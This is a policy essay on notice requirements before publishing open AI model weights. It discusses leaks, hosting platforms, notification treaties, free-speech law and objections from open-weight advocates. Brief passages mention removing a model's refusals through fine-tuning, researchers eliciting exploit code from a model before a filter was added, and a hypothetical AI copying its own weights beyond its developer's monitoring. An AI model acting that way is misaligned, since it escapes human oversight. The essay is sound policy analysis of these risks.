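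A notice duty would have been harder to enforce against EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. It published GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, in February 2022, about a year before it became a registered non-profit. An official enforcing the duty at the time of release would have found no organisation to fine, only individuals in several countries. But like BigScience, the volunteers needed somebody else's computers, and they trained the model on chips from CoreWeave, a cloud company. A rule could require such suppliers to ask for the name of a responsible person before a very large training run.

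#### A model trained on volunteers' machines

Some projects don't need a single supplier. The largest documented run of this kind by late 2026 appears to be *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could take part without approval, while two earlier projects, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion), admitted only approved participants. Covenant-72B did about as well as conventionally trained models of similar size, but its developers caution that the comparisons weren't fully controlled because the models differed in training data and methods.

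In *Agora* (2026), 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days while participants joined and left. Each participant held only one stage of the model, and nobody involved ever had the complete weights, so a duty to notify placed on "whoever holds the weights" would have applied to no one during training. Placing the duty on whoever organises the run would work better, since somebody still has to write the software, choose the data and start the process.

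These models are far from the frontier. Kimi K3 has about 39 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B. Agora trained its model on 500 billion tokens, which took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token). The EU's threshold for systemic risk is nearly 400 times higher, and the same machines would need more than 40 years to reach it at the same pace. Volunteers with better hardware would need less time, but a run of that size would probably still be publicly visible for months, so officials would have some warning even if the organiser were anonymous.

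#### Someone who alters and re-uploads published weights

A derivative needs fresh notice if its capabilities exceed those in the original assessment, but there must also be someone to give it. Tse and colleagues write that under the EU's rules, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

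That threshold covers a company that retrains a model on a large scale, but not someone who trains away a model's refusals, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power. That person may be known only by a username. The original developer's worst-case assessment has to cover this case because no later notice will. The developer's licence won't help much, since Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads a derivative. They also consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone alters an open model to do harm.

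### What happened when weights leaked

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file directly from one another's computers. Copies promptly appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face. By 6 March The Verge was asking a developer known as shawwn whether he had got the models running himself or had just repackaged the download.

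Meta sent takedown requests after LLaMA leaked. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, shared a notice that Meta had asked for the removal of one user's LLaMA repository. Such requests can remove a page, but they can do little about BitTorrent, which has no central copy to delete. If Meta had announced a 30-day wait before release on 24 February, the leak would have left defenders with only seven days.

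A Mistral model leaked in January 2024. *Re: NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's comment to the US government, notes that the link appeared anonymously on 4chan. The file was also on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. He didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might credit Mistral.

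MIRI argues that weights are easier to protect when they are in fewer places, because a developer can guard each one better. The Mistral case supports this. During a waiting period, a developer should therefore send the weights only to testers who need to alter the model or look inside it. Other partners can test the model through hosted access, which gives them no weights to leak.

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 themselves, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. A one-day delay between upload and publication, with a form to confirm that the tests were complete, could have prevented the premature release.

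None of these models would worry officials much by the standards of late 2026. The theft of a leading closed model would be more serious than any of the three leaks, because defenders who expected four months between a closed model and its open equivalent would get none. The thief might keep the file private for a while before publishing it. MIRI also describes a case in which nobody decides to release a model, because the AI system copies its own weights to a place where its developer can't monitor it. In 2024, MIRI thought the models of the time probably couldn't do this.

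Researchers are looking for ways to make stolen weights useless. MIRI mentions models that run only on particular chips, and Tse and colleagues describe encrypted weights that need an authorised decryption step. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of encryption works on a frontier model. It would suit closed models better than open ones, since an open release is meant to let anyone run the model.

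### Hosting platforms as a checkpoint

Most people will download a model from one of a few sites, whoever made it. Tse and colleagues regard these sites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining means of control after a release. Hugging Face, by far the best-known site, has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Nvidia.

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and exposed passwords, lets developers restrict who may download a model, and responds to complaints under its content policy. ModelScope belongs to Alibaba and operates under Chinese law, which requires online platforms to verify users' identities and stop the spread of illegal content. Neither platform appears to test how dangerous a model is before making it public.

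#### A notice field and a short hold

Platforms could start with a few extra questions on the upload form:

- Which model is this based on, and what has changed?
- Who is responsible for it, and how can officials reach them?
- Does the release need notice, and if so, what is the reference number?

An honest developer would need a minute or two to answer. Others could lie, but a false answer would give the platform a clear reason to remove the page and give officials evidence for any later fine. The form would probably be most useful with companies that don't know about the rule.

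A platform could also hold some uploads for, say, 72 hours, perhaps those of models above a certain size that have no reference number and aren't exact copies of something already public. If one in 10,000 of the models now on Hugging Face met those conditions, its staff would have had to look at about 300 in the platform's whole history. Developers can already upload files privately and make them public later, so the hold would require little new technology. During the hold, the platform could also check that the file is the version the assessors tested.

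A developer could give platforms a digital fingerprint of each unpublished weight file, so that they could automatically block exact copies if the weights were stolen. A competent thief would know that compressing or slightly altering the weights changes the fingerprint. But the block would still stop people who simply repost whatever they find, who account for much of the early spread.

#### Ways around the platforms

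File sharing avoids all of this. Companies use it as well as thieves, and Mistral announced its Mixtral 8x7B model in December 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link. Large files take longer to share this way. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 35 hours to download over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which will deter casual users but probably not a criminal group.

Developers can also choose a different platform. If Hugging Face held uploads for three days and ModelScope didn't, some companies would publish on ModelScope first and users elsewhere would copy the files from there. A hold would therefore need at least the American and Chinese platforms to agree, and probably their governments too. A notice field would give developers less reason to switch platforms, because it wouldn't delay releases.

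#### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The companies still need regulatory clearance and hope to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia's filing with the American securities regulator commits it to let users keep uploading and downloading models of their choosing, "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices". A notice field would easily fit that commitment. A hold would probably fit it if the law required one, but Nvidia would have trouble introducing one voluntarily.

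Nvidia's commercial interests point the same way, because it sells the chips on which many people run open models and gains when more of these models are released. Michael Monaghan, an investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), thinks that keeping Hugging Face neutral between chipmakers "retains the developers". Hugging Face may likewise lose the developers who made it worth $12.9 billion if its safety checks are stricter than its rivals'.

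Both companies also signed the July 2026 letter in defence of open weights. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* notes that the signatories accepted that releases carry risks and called for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions. A short notification form for a small number of very capable models is a narrowly targeted safeguard, so officials could reasonably ask the signatories to support it.

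After the sale, a notice rule that relied on Hugging Face would have Nvidia checking its own releases. Nvidia says it has put more than 500 of its own models on the platform and is the largest contributor there. Notices should therefore go to a government or another outside body as well as to the platform. However, Nvidia also says it can help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, and it could certainly afford to. Chinese developers might respond to American ownership by relying more on ModelScope, which would make Hugging Face a less useful place to check models because less traffic would pass through it.

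### Notice after the event

A fast warning after a release still has some value when nobody can give notice in advance. Most people need days to hear about a leaked model, download it and learn to use it, and stripping its safeguards takes longer. Two treaties and one of the 2001 draft articles show how such a warning could work.

Article 17 of the 2001 articles requires the state of origin to notify the states at risk from an emergency "without delay". The International Law Commission takes this to mean as soon as the state learns of the emergency, and by the fastest means available. The emergency may have a natural or a human cause, and it need not be completely unexpected. Article 16 requires states to make contingency plans beforehand, and the commentary recommends national contact points and early-warning systems. For AI, that would mean countries agreeing in advance which office in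 each country receives urgent notifications at any hour.

Under the Cartagena Protocol, a state that learns of a release of modified organisms on its territory must notify the countries at risk and the Biosafety Clearing-House if the organisms may unintentionally cross a border and do significant harm. The notice covers what escaped and roughly how much, when and how it happened, what harm may follow, how to limit it, and whom to contact. The state must also consult those countries immediately about how to respond. This rule is the closest match for leaked weights because the duty starts when the government learns of the release, whoever caused it.

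States can agree on such rules quickly after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and governments signed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. It took effect a month later and now has 127 parties. A state that has an accident must inform the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that could be affected. The International Law Commission lists the required details, which include the time and place, the probable cause, the nature of the release, the protective measures and how the radioactivity is likely to spread.

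The nuclear convention has an advantage that a rule for weights would lack, because a government that hides a reactor accident can expect other countries to detect the fallout. A Swedish power station detected the radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted to the accident. The theft of a model leaves no trace outside the developer's network until someone publishes or uses the model, so both the company and its government could be tempted to keep quiet.

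The existing reporting rules for AI are too slow or too narrow for this. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have five days to report a theft of weights to the AI Office. California's SB 53 makes a theft reportable only if it leads to death or injury. A duty to tell the home government within 24 hours, and for that government to pass on a warning within another 24, would be much more useful. A warning might look like this invented one:

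> Someone copied the weights of Cedar from a contractor's account on 3 March. A download link appeared on a public forum this morning. The stolen version is the one we tested in February, and with its safeguards removed it scored 66 on the hospital-network test. It can find fourteen critical flaws that still have no patch, and we have told the maintainers. We have attached file fingerprints and a contact number.

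The developer could send this within hours only if it had already done the worst-case assessment, so it has good reason to finish the assessment before any outsider receives the weights rather than shortly before the planned release.

Once warned, platforms can block the fingerprints, and cloud companies can watch for customers who try to run the model. Maintainers can publish urgent patches early, since an embargo no longer protects anyone once attackers have the tool that found the flaws. Governments could use the same channel when a foreign developer publishes a dangerous model without telling anyone, or when testers discover after a release that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed. Tse and colleagues likewise say that if a published model turns out to be in the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

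### How much of the risk notice can reach

Nobody has measured how the risk from open weights divides between these kinds of releaser, so the figures below are guesses that show how the answer depends on the assumptions. They cover only models at or near the frontier. A release counts as "reached" if a government learns of it and receives a proper assessment early enough to act.

| How the weights become public | Assumed share of the risk | Reached if all major states take part | Reached if China stays out |
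|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release by a company | 80 | 72 | 18 |
| Derivative that goes beyond the original assessment | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Leak or theft | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Collective or volunteer run | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 21 |

The table attributes most of the risk to companies because only they can currently pay for frontier training and every derivative starts from a model someone else made. It assumes that nine in ten companies obey the rule where one exists, and that Chinese companies account for three quarters of the risk from planned releases. It also assumes that officials can reach a quarter of the risk from derivatives and half of the risk from collectives.

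On these figures, notice could plausibly cover about three quarters of the risk with China's participation and about a fifth without it. The EU's rules might make up part of the difference, because they apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. If those rules covered half of the Chinese releases and the companies complied at the same rate, the lower total would rise from 21 to 48. For this to work, the Article 52 notice would have to include a release date and a worst-case assessment, neither of which it currently requires.

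The estimate also depends on how much of the risk comes from leaks and thefts. If their share were 30% instead of 10%, the higher total would fall from 75 to about 58. Their share could rise if closed models moved further ahead of open ones, making stolen copies more valuable, or if notice rules led developers to keep their best models closed while thieves kept trying to steal them.

Advance notice also wouldn't prevent all the harm it warns about. If hospitals, maintainers and governments used the warning to prevent a third of that harm, notice would reduce the total by 25% in the better case and 7% in the worse one. Faster patching would raise both figures and also help against stolen models.

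## The case against prior notice made by advocates of open weights

Prior notice might cost more than it was worth, even if it prevented a quarter of the harm from open-weight releases. Many advocates of open weights expect rules on releases to be expensive, but most of them have written about bans and licences, and an argument against a ban doesn't always apply to a requirement to give notice.

### Who objects, and to what

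Nvidia's joint letter, published on 24 July 2026, had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 235 in *Open letters about AI development*. An August copy of the letter also lists Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. The signatories oppose prohibiting open weights and "premature restrictions", but the letter does not mention prior notice. They want rigorous evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms, so some of them could probably accept a notice rule, while others would call it premature.

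Two days before the letter, more than 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House science adviser and the commerce secretary to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. An executive at the coding company Replit, which signed the July letter, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. Companies like Replit mostly build products on other people's models, so they would not have to file notices themselves, but the rule would delay their access to new models.

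The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, is one of the few objectors to address notice itself. In comments to the NTIA, CDT (2024) argued that courts would probably treat a requirement to get a licence before publishing weights as a restraint on speech, and that they might or might not accept a duty to inform the government beforehand. Academic critics such as Kapoor and colleagues mainly want evidence of marginal risk before governments restrict anything, which bears more on what a rule should cover than on whether to have one.

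Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("The open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that the signatories were speaking in their own interest. Many American start-ups depend on cheap Chinese models and would have to pay closed suppliers without them. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the founding of one signatory, a lobbying group called the American Innovators Network, and both also signed separately. Huxiu attributed the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to their interest in selling expensive closed models. That explanation looks less convincing now that OpenAI and Google have signed, although a closed developer gives up little by signing a letter that opposes only bans. Closed developers would still gain if rules slowed down their open competitors.

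### Delay also slows defenders

Anyone who has a model's weights can test it and publish what they find, while a closed model can fail in ways outsiders never detect. The July signatories therefore think openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. They add that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use. If they're right, a waiting period means less scrutiny of the model and worse tools for defenders.

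The advocates' best example is the attack on Hugging Face. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that it first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's guardrails couldn't recognise that Hugging Face was defending itself. The company then switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

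The dates in this example are a problem for supporters of notice. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. A 30-day wait from 16 June would have ended on 16 July, so Hugging Face would have had to manage without the weights of the model it used.

Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have used an older open model. It could also have used Z.ai's hosted service, but that would have meant sending records of a live intrusion to another company. Z.ai might have filed its notice while it was still testing, which would have delayed the release by less than 30 days. A narrow rule might not have covered GLM-5.2 at all. But early access for defenders, the usual answer, wouldn't have helped much, because Hugging Face didn't know in June that it would need the model in July. A notice rule should probably let a developer give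 the weights early to an organisation that is under attack.

The argument from scrutiny is weaker than the argument from defence. Huxiu objects to the comparison with open-source software because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. Outsiders can still test the weights, but if they find a dangerous ability, they can't remove it from an attacker's copy. That is a reason to do as much testing as possible before release, even though a few auditors will never try as many things as thousands of outsiders.

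CDT cited studies by RAND and OpenAI in which people planning simulated biological attacks did not do significantly better with a language model than with the internet alone. It argued that the main obstacles to an attack were materials and logistics, so governments would do better to screen orders for synthetic DNA and detect outbreaks early. It also warned that slowing biotechnology could prolong the period in which defences are weak.

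Those studies tested models that are now very old, and novices in the March 2026 biosecurity trial did much better with newer models than with internet search. CDT itself said future open models might cross a threshold, and that governments should build ways to find out when one does. Its advice about DNA screening is still good, and notice would help companies follow it.

### What notice would cost small developers

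Many small companies can't train a large model, so they adapt one that someone else has published. CDT worried that limits on the supply of such models would hurt these firms most. It cited a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. Open models have also spread widely, with Meta reporting more than 100 million downloads of its Llama models by December 2023.

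There seems to be no published estimate of what a notice rule for weights would cost. The notice itself is short, so most of the expense would be the assessment. If a thorough assessment costs about a million dollars, the minimum computing budget of the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, the burden depends heavily on who has to pay it. The training budgets here are invented:

| Developer | Spent on training | Assessment as a share of that |
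|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Company that retrains a public model on a large scale | $5 million | 20% |
| Start-up that fine-tunes a public model | $50,000 | 2,000% |

A rule that covers only models at or near the frontier would exempt start-ups, and large laboratories can afford the assessment. Mid-sized companies that build on an existing model are the difficult case, because further training can add dangerous abilities at a fraction of the original cost. These companies could rely on the base model's assessment where it already covers their changes, and a shared testing service would make any remaining testing cheaper. Without arrangements like these, the objection that the rule is too burdensome is largely correct for companies of this size.

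An open developer would also lose time. A 30-day wait that starts when the model is finished would extend a four-month lag behind closed models to about five months. A closed rival could launch without waiting, unless the rule covered closed models too, as Dario Amodei has proposed for testing. Filing the notice during final testing would reduce the delay.

CDT's larger worry is concentration of power. If a handful of companies supply everyone's models, those companies decide what knowledge and expression the models allow, and people treated unfairly by one widely used model may be treated the same way everywhere. The July signatories add that each of a few closed suppliers would be a point of failure. These are strong arguments against a ban, but a month's notice leaves the same models available to the same people. It would concentrate power only if the trouble of complying led some developers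 to keep their models closed. Nobody knows how many would, though officials running a notice scheme could at least ask developers each year which releases they had dropped and why.

### From notice to permission

Officials who know about a release in advance may start deciding whether it can go ahead. Something like this happened to two closed models in June 2026, soon after President Trump signed an executive order that made government review of frontier models voluntary.

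#### Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected security organisations. The company had worked with American officials for weeks to test Fable's safeguards. The officials raised no objection when it announced the planned release, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

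On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

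A report from Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

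#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials before its launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, it opened the model only to a small group of partners. It said publicly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The Decoder reports that Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead without the agreement of more agencies.

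Quartz (2026) reports that only about 20 partners had access until 9 July, when the administration approved a broad release. By then, Altman was describing the process as a "collaborative back and forth". But OpenAI had said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The process had gone from a voluntary review to a list of approved customers in 24 days.

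#### How much this says about open weights

In one respect, open-weight developers have more to fear from prior notice than closed developers do. The government could let Fable 5 launch and change its mind three days later because Anthropic still held the weights. It could not do that with an open release, so an official with doubts would have to act before the upload, and would know from the notice exactly how long they had.

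It isn't clear what power officials could use to block a release. The June executive order doesn't authorise them to require a licence for publishing a model, and American export rules generally don't apply to published technology. But weights still on a developer's servers aren't published, so a government lawyer might argue that an order like the one against Fable 5 could forbid the upload. No court seems to have ruled on that. Officials can also informally press a large company that wants government contracts, though this would work less well on a volunteer group.

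Neither episode resulted from a notice law, however. The government already had early access to Fable 5 and intervened only after the launch. GPT-5.6 went through a review with no published criteria and no binding deadline. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that supports AI safety rules, told CNN that the approach in the Fable case was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic asked for a statutory process, although it wants one that would let the government block unsafe models. The two cases are good evidence that American officials will try to control a model they fear, but they don't show that a notice requirement makes this more likely. A law might have given OpenAI a fixed deadline to hold the officials to.

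### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish the source code for Snuffle, an encryption algorithm, or the paper that described it. In the case usually known as *Bernstein v. United States*, a district court held that source code is a form of expression, like mathematical or musical notation. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional.

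In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein, but only about source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read. The ruling expressly left out object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but the rehearing never produced a decision, so the best-known ruling for "code is speech" isn't binding. Accounts differ on how the case ended. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his work. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it.

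Other courts have accepted part of its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it applied a less demanding test, under which the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

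#### Source code and weights

Rozenshtein thinks weights fall outside this protection, because even a skilled engineer can't understand a list of billions of numbers by reading it. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. Mark and Scher also think courts would probably protect a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they have a reason to hope for that outcome because they want governments to restrict dangerous models.

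CDT concedes that nobody can read weights directly, but argues that they may be more expressive than encryption code because they reflect a vast amount of human language and people use them to produce text. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes a related argument that the First Amendment protects what AI models write, since Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever the source. A court could accept that and still find that people don't need the weights to exercise the right, because most people use hosted models. The question was still open in April 2026, when Trevino and Nikolich (2026) devoted a paper to it, *Securing the Weights*.

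#### Notice without a veto

A notice rule raises few problems of this kind unless weights are speech, in which case its timing matters a great deal. CDT writes that requiring developers to inform the government on the day of publication or later isn't a prior restraint. Requiring them to do so earlier might be an informal one, because officials could use the time to press the developer not to publish. That worry was fairly abstract in 2024, but the GPT-5.6 episode has made it much more concrete. CDT also thinks a court could uphold early disclosure if the government needs it to respond to a serious risk, and it doesn't predict which view would win.

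A waiting period is harder to defend than notice alone, because the law forbids publication for those 30 days even if the government can't extend them. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow even a full approval requirement if it comes with enough procedural protection. CDT, which is much less keen on licences, says this protection would have to include clear and objective criteria, a time limit, and prompt court review. A waiting period with all of these should be easier to defend than a licence, since the developer can publish when it ends, regardless of what officials think.

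The contents of the notice matter too, because the First Amendment limits what the government can make people say. Courts are generally more lenient about factual disclosures by businesses, and CDT advises regulators to ask about a model's capabilities and not about the opinions it expresses. Asking how well a model can break into hospital networks is therefore legally safer than asking how much disinformation it writes. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that even ordinary state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information could violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test case.

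An American court would probably uphold a rule requiring a short notice from commercial developers about measurable dangers, but it might well strike down a long wait based on vague criteria. Mark and Scher also think that an agency would need a new law from Congress before it could require approval, and it is sensible to assume that a compulsory wait would need one too. None of this applies to China or the EU, which have their own laws on expression.

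### Releases that move elsewhere

The July signatories warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Much of the best work on open weights is already done overseas. If the rule applied only to American companies, Meta would have to wait a month to release a model while China's Moonshot could release its own immediately, and some users would choose whichever came out first.

This has happened with stricter rules. When Americans needed a licence to publish strong encryption, the OpenBSD operating system could include it because the project was based in Canada. Companies can also stay where they are and exclude a region. Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to companies based in the EU, after Meta complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

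A company is unlikely to move its staff abroad to avoid a 30-day wait, and uploading to a foreign platform wouldn't help if the duty follows the company. Excluding a region from a release does little for safety or compliance, because people copy the files across borders. So the rule would probably displace few developers, but users could leave more easily because they can switch models in an afternoon.

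But displacement does less damage to a notice rule than to a ban, because notice still has some benefit when only some countries take part, though the benefit shrinks as fewer do. A US ban on a model would achieve almost nothing if a Chinese company published an equally dangerous one. Under a notice rule, hospitals would still have a warning about Meta's model even if Moonshot gave none about its own. Some of the patches maintainers wrote in response to Meta's notice would also protect against Moonshot's model, because two strong models will often find the same flaws.

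The competitive disadvantage shrinks much less, because the Americans have to wait no matter how many others do. A country that goes first could therefore give its rule an end date, such as three years, and renew it only if other major states have adopted something similar. It could also reduce the disadvantage by covering any company that offers a model on its market, as the EU does, although some uploads will still escape every rule.

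### Countries without their own laboratories

Most countries have no company that could train a frontier model. They depend on hosted models from the United States or China, or on weights that their own people can download and run. The July signatories hardly discuss these countries, because they are writing about American leadership, but the Fable order strongly supports the case for open weights there. The order targeted every foreign national, and when Mythos 5 came back on 26 June, it went first to some American organisations. A foreign hospital or ministry that had built its systems on Fable 5 lost them overnight because of a decision by a government that doesn't answer to it. If it had used an open-weight model, it would have kept any weights it had already downloaded.

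Open weights also save people in these countries from paying an American company for every request. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a lot for a small clinic. Governments without an AI laboratory of their own could reasonably ask why richer states should delay their access to protect them.

Supporters of notice can answer that countries with few security specialists and old hospital computers may suffer most from misuse, because they are easy targets and an attacker can download the weights from anywhere. But this supports notice only if the country can use the warning. A government without a testing centre, or without anyone on call to read the message, would bear the delay and get little in return. Advocates of open weights have a stronger case here than supporters of notice usually admit.

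There doesn't seem to be any survey of what these governments want, so the claims either side makes on their behalf are mostly guesses. The governments also can't decide separately whether to keep the wait, because once the weights are released, people in any country can download them.

A fair procedure could still help countries without AI laboratories. Every government could receive the warning in a form that a hospital administrator can act on. During the wait, developers could offer hosted access at a low price to local companies as well as security teams. Governments without laboratories could also help set the length of the wait, since they would bear much of the burden. The 2001 articles on cross-border harm already require states to weigh an activity's advantages along with its risks, and the states that receive the notice would share in those advantages.

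### A rule that meets most of the objections

Most objectors could probably live with a rule along these lines:

1. The duty covers developers who publish models at or near the frontier, and further-trained versions that clearly exceed what the base model's assessors found. Everyone else is exempt without having to apply.
2. The developer files a complete notice 30 days before the upload and may do so while it is still testing. Officials have five working days to say what is missing. If they don't reply, the notice counts as complete.
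3. On the thirtieth day the developer may publish. Silence counts as no objection. Officials can ask for more time, but only in writing, and the developer can refuse.
4. The notice law gives no agency the power to forbid a release or attach conditions to it. A government that wants to stop a release under some other law has to persuade a court within the 30 days.
5. After the release, officials publish every request they made to the developer, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.
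6. An organisation under attack can receive the weights early.
7. The law expires after three years. Before renewing it, legislators see how many notices arrived, what they cost, which releases developers dropped and which flaws maintainers fixed in time.

The third and fourth points do the most to keep a notice requirement from becoming a permission requirement. An understaffed office that failed to respond would only miss its chance to comment, whereas under the Cartagena Protocol, which has the opposite rule on silence, it could hold up a shipment by doing nothing. The fifth point is meant to limit informal pressure. Lutnick could still phone the developer, but he would have to follow the call with a written request that would later be made public.

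The fourth point would be the hardest to pass. The order against Fable 5 used existing export-control powers, and a new notice law wouldn't limit those powers unless Congress said so explicitly. Legislators who worry about dangerous models may not want to limit them. If a notice described a model that made a serious biological attack much easier, and the developer refused to wait, officials would have 30 days under this rule to persuade the developer or a court. If they failed, they could only help others prepare.
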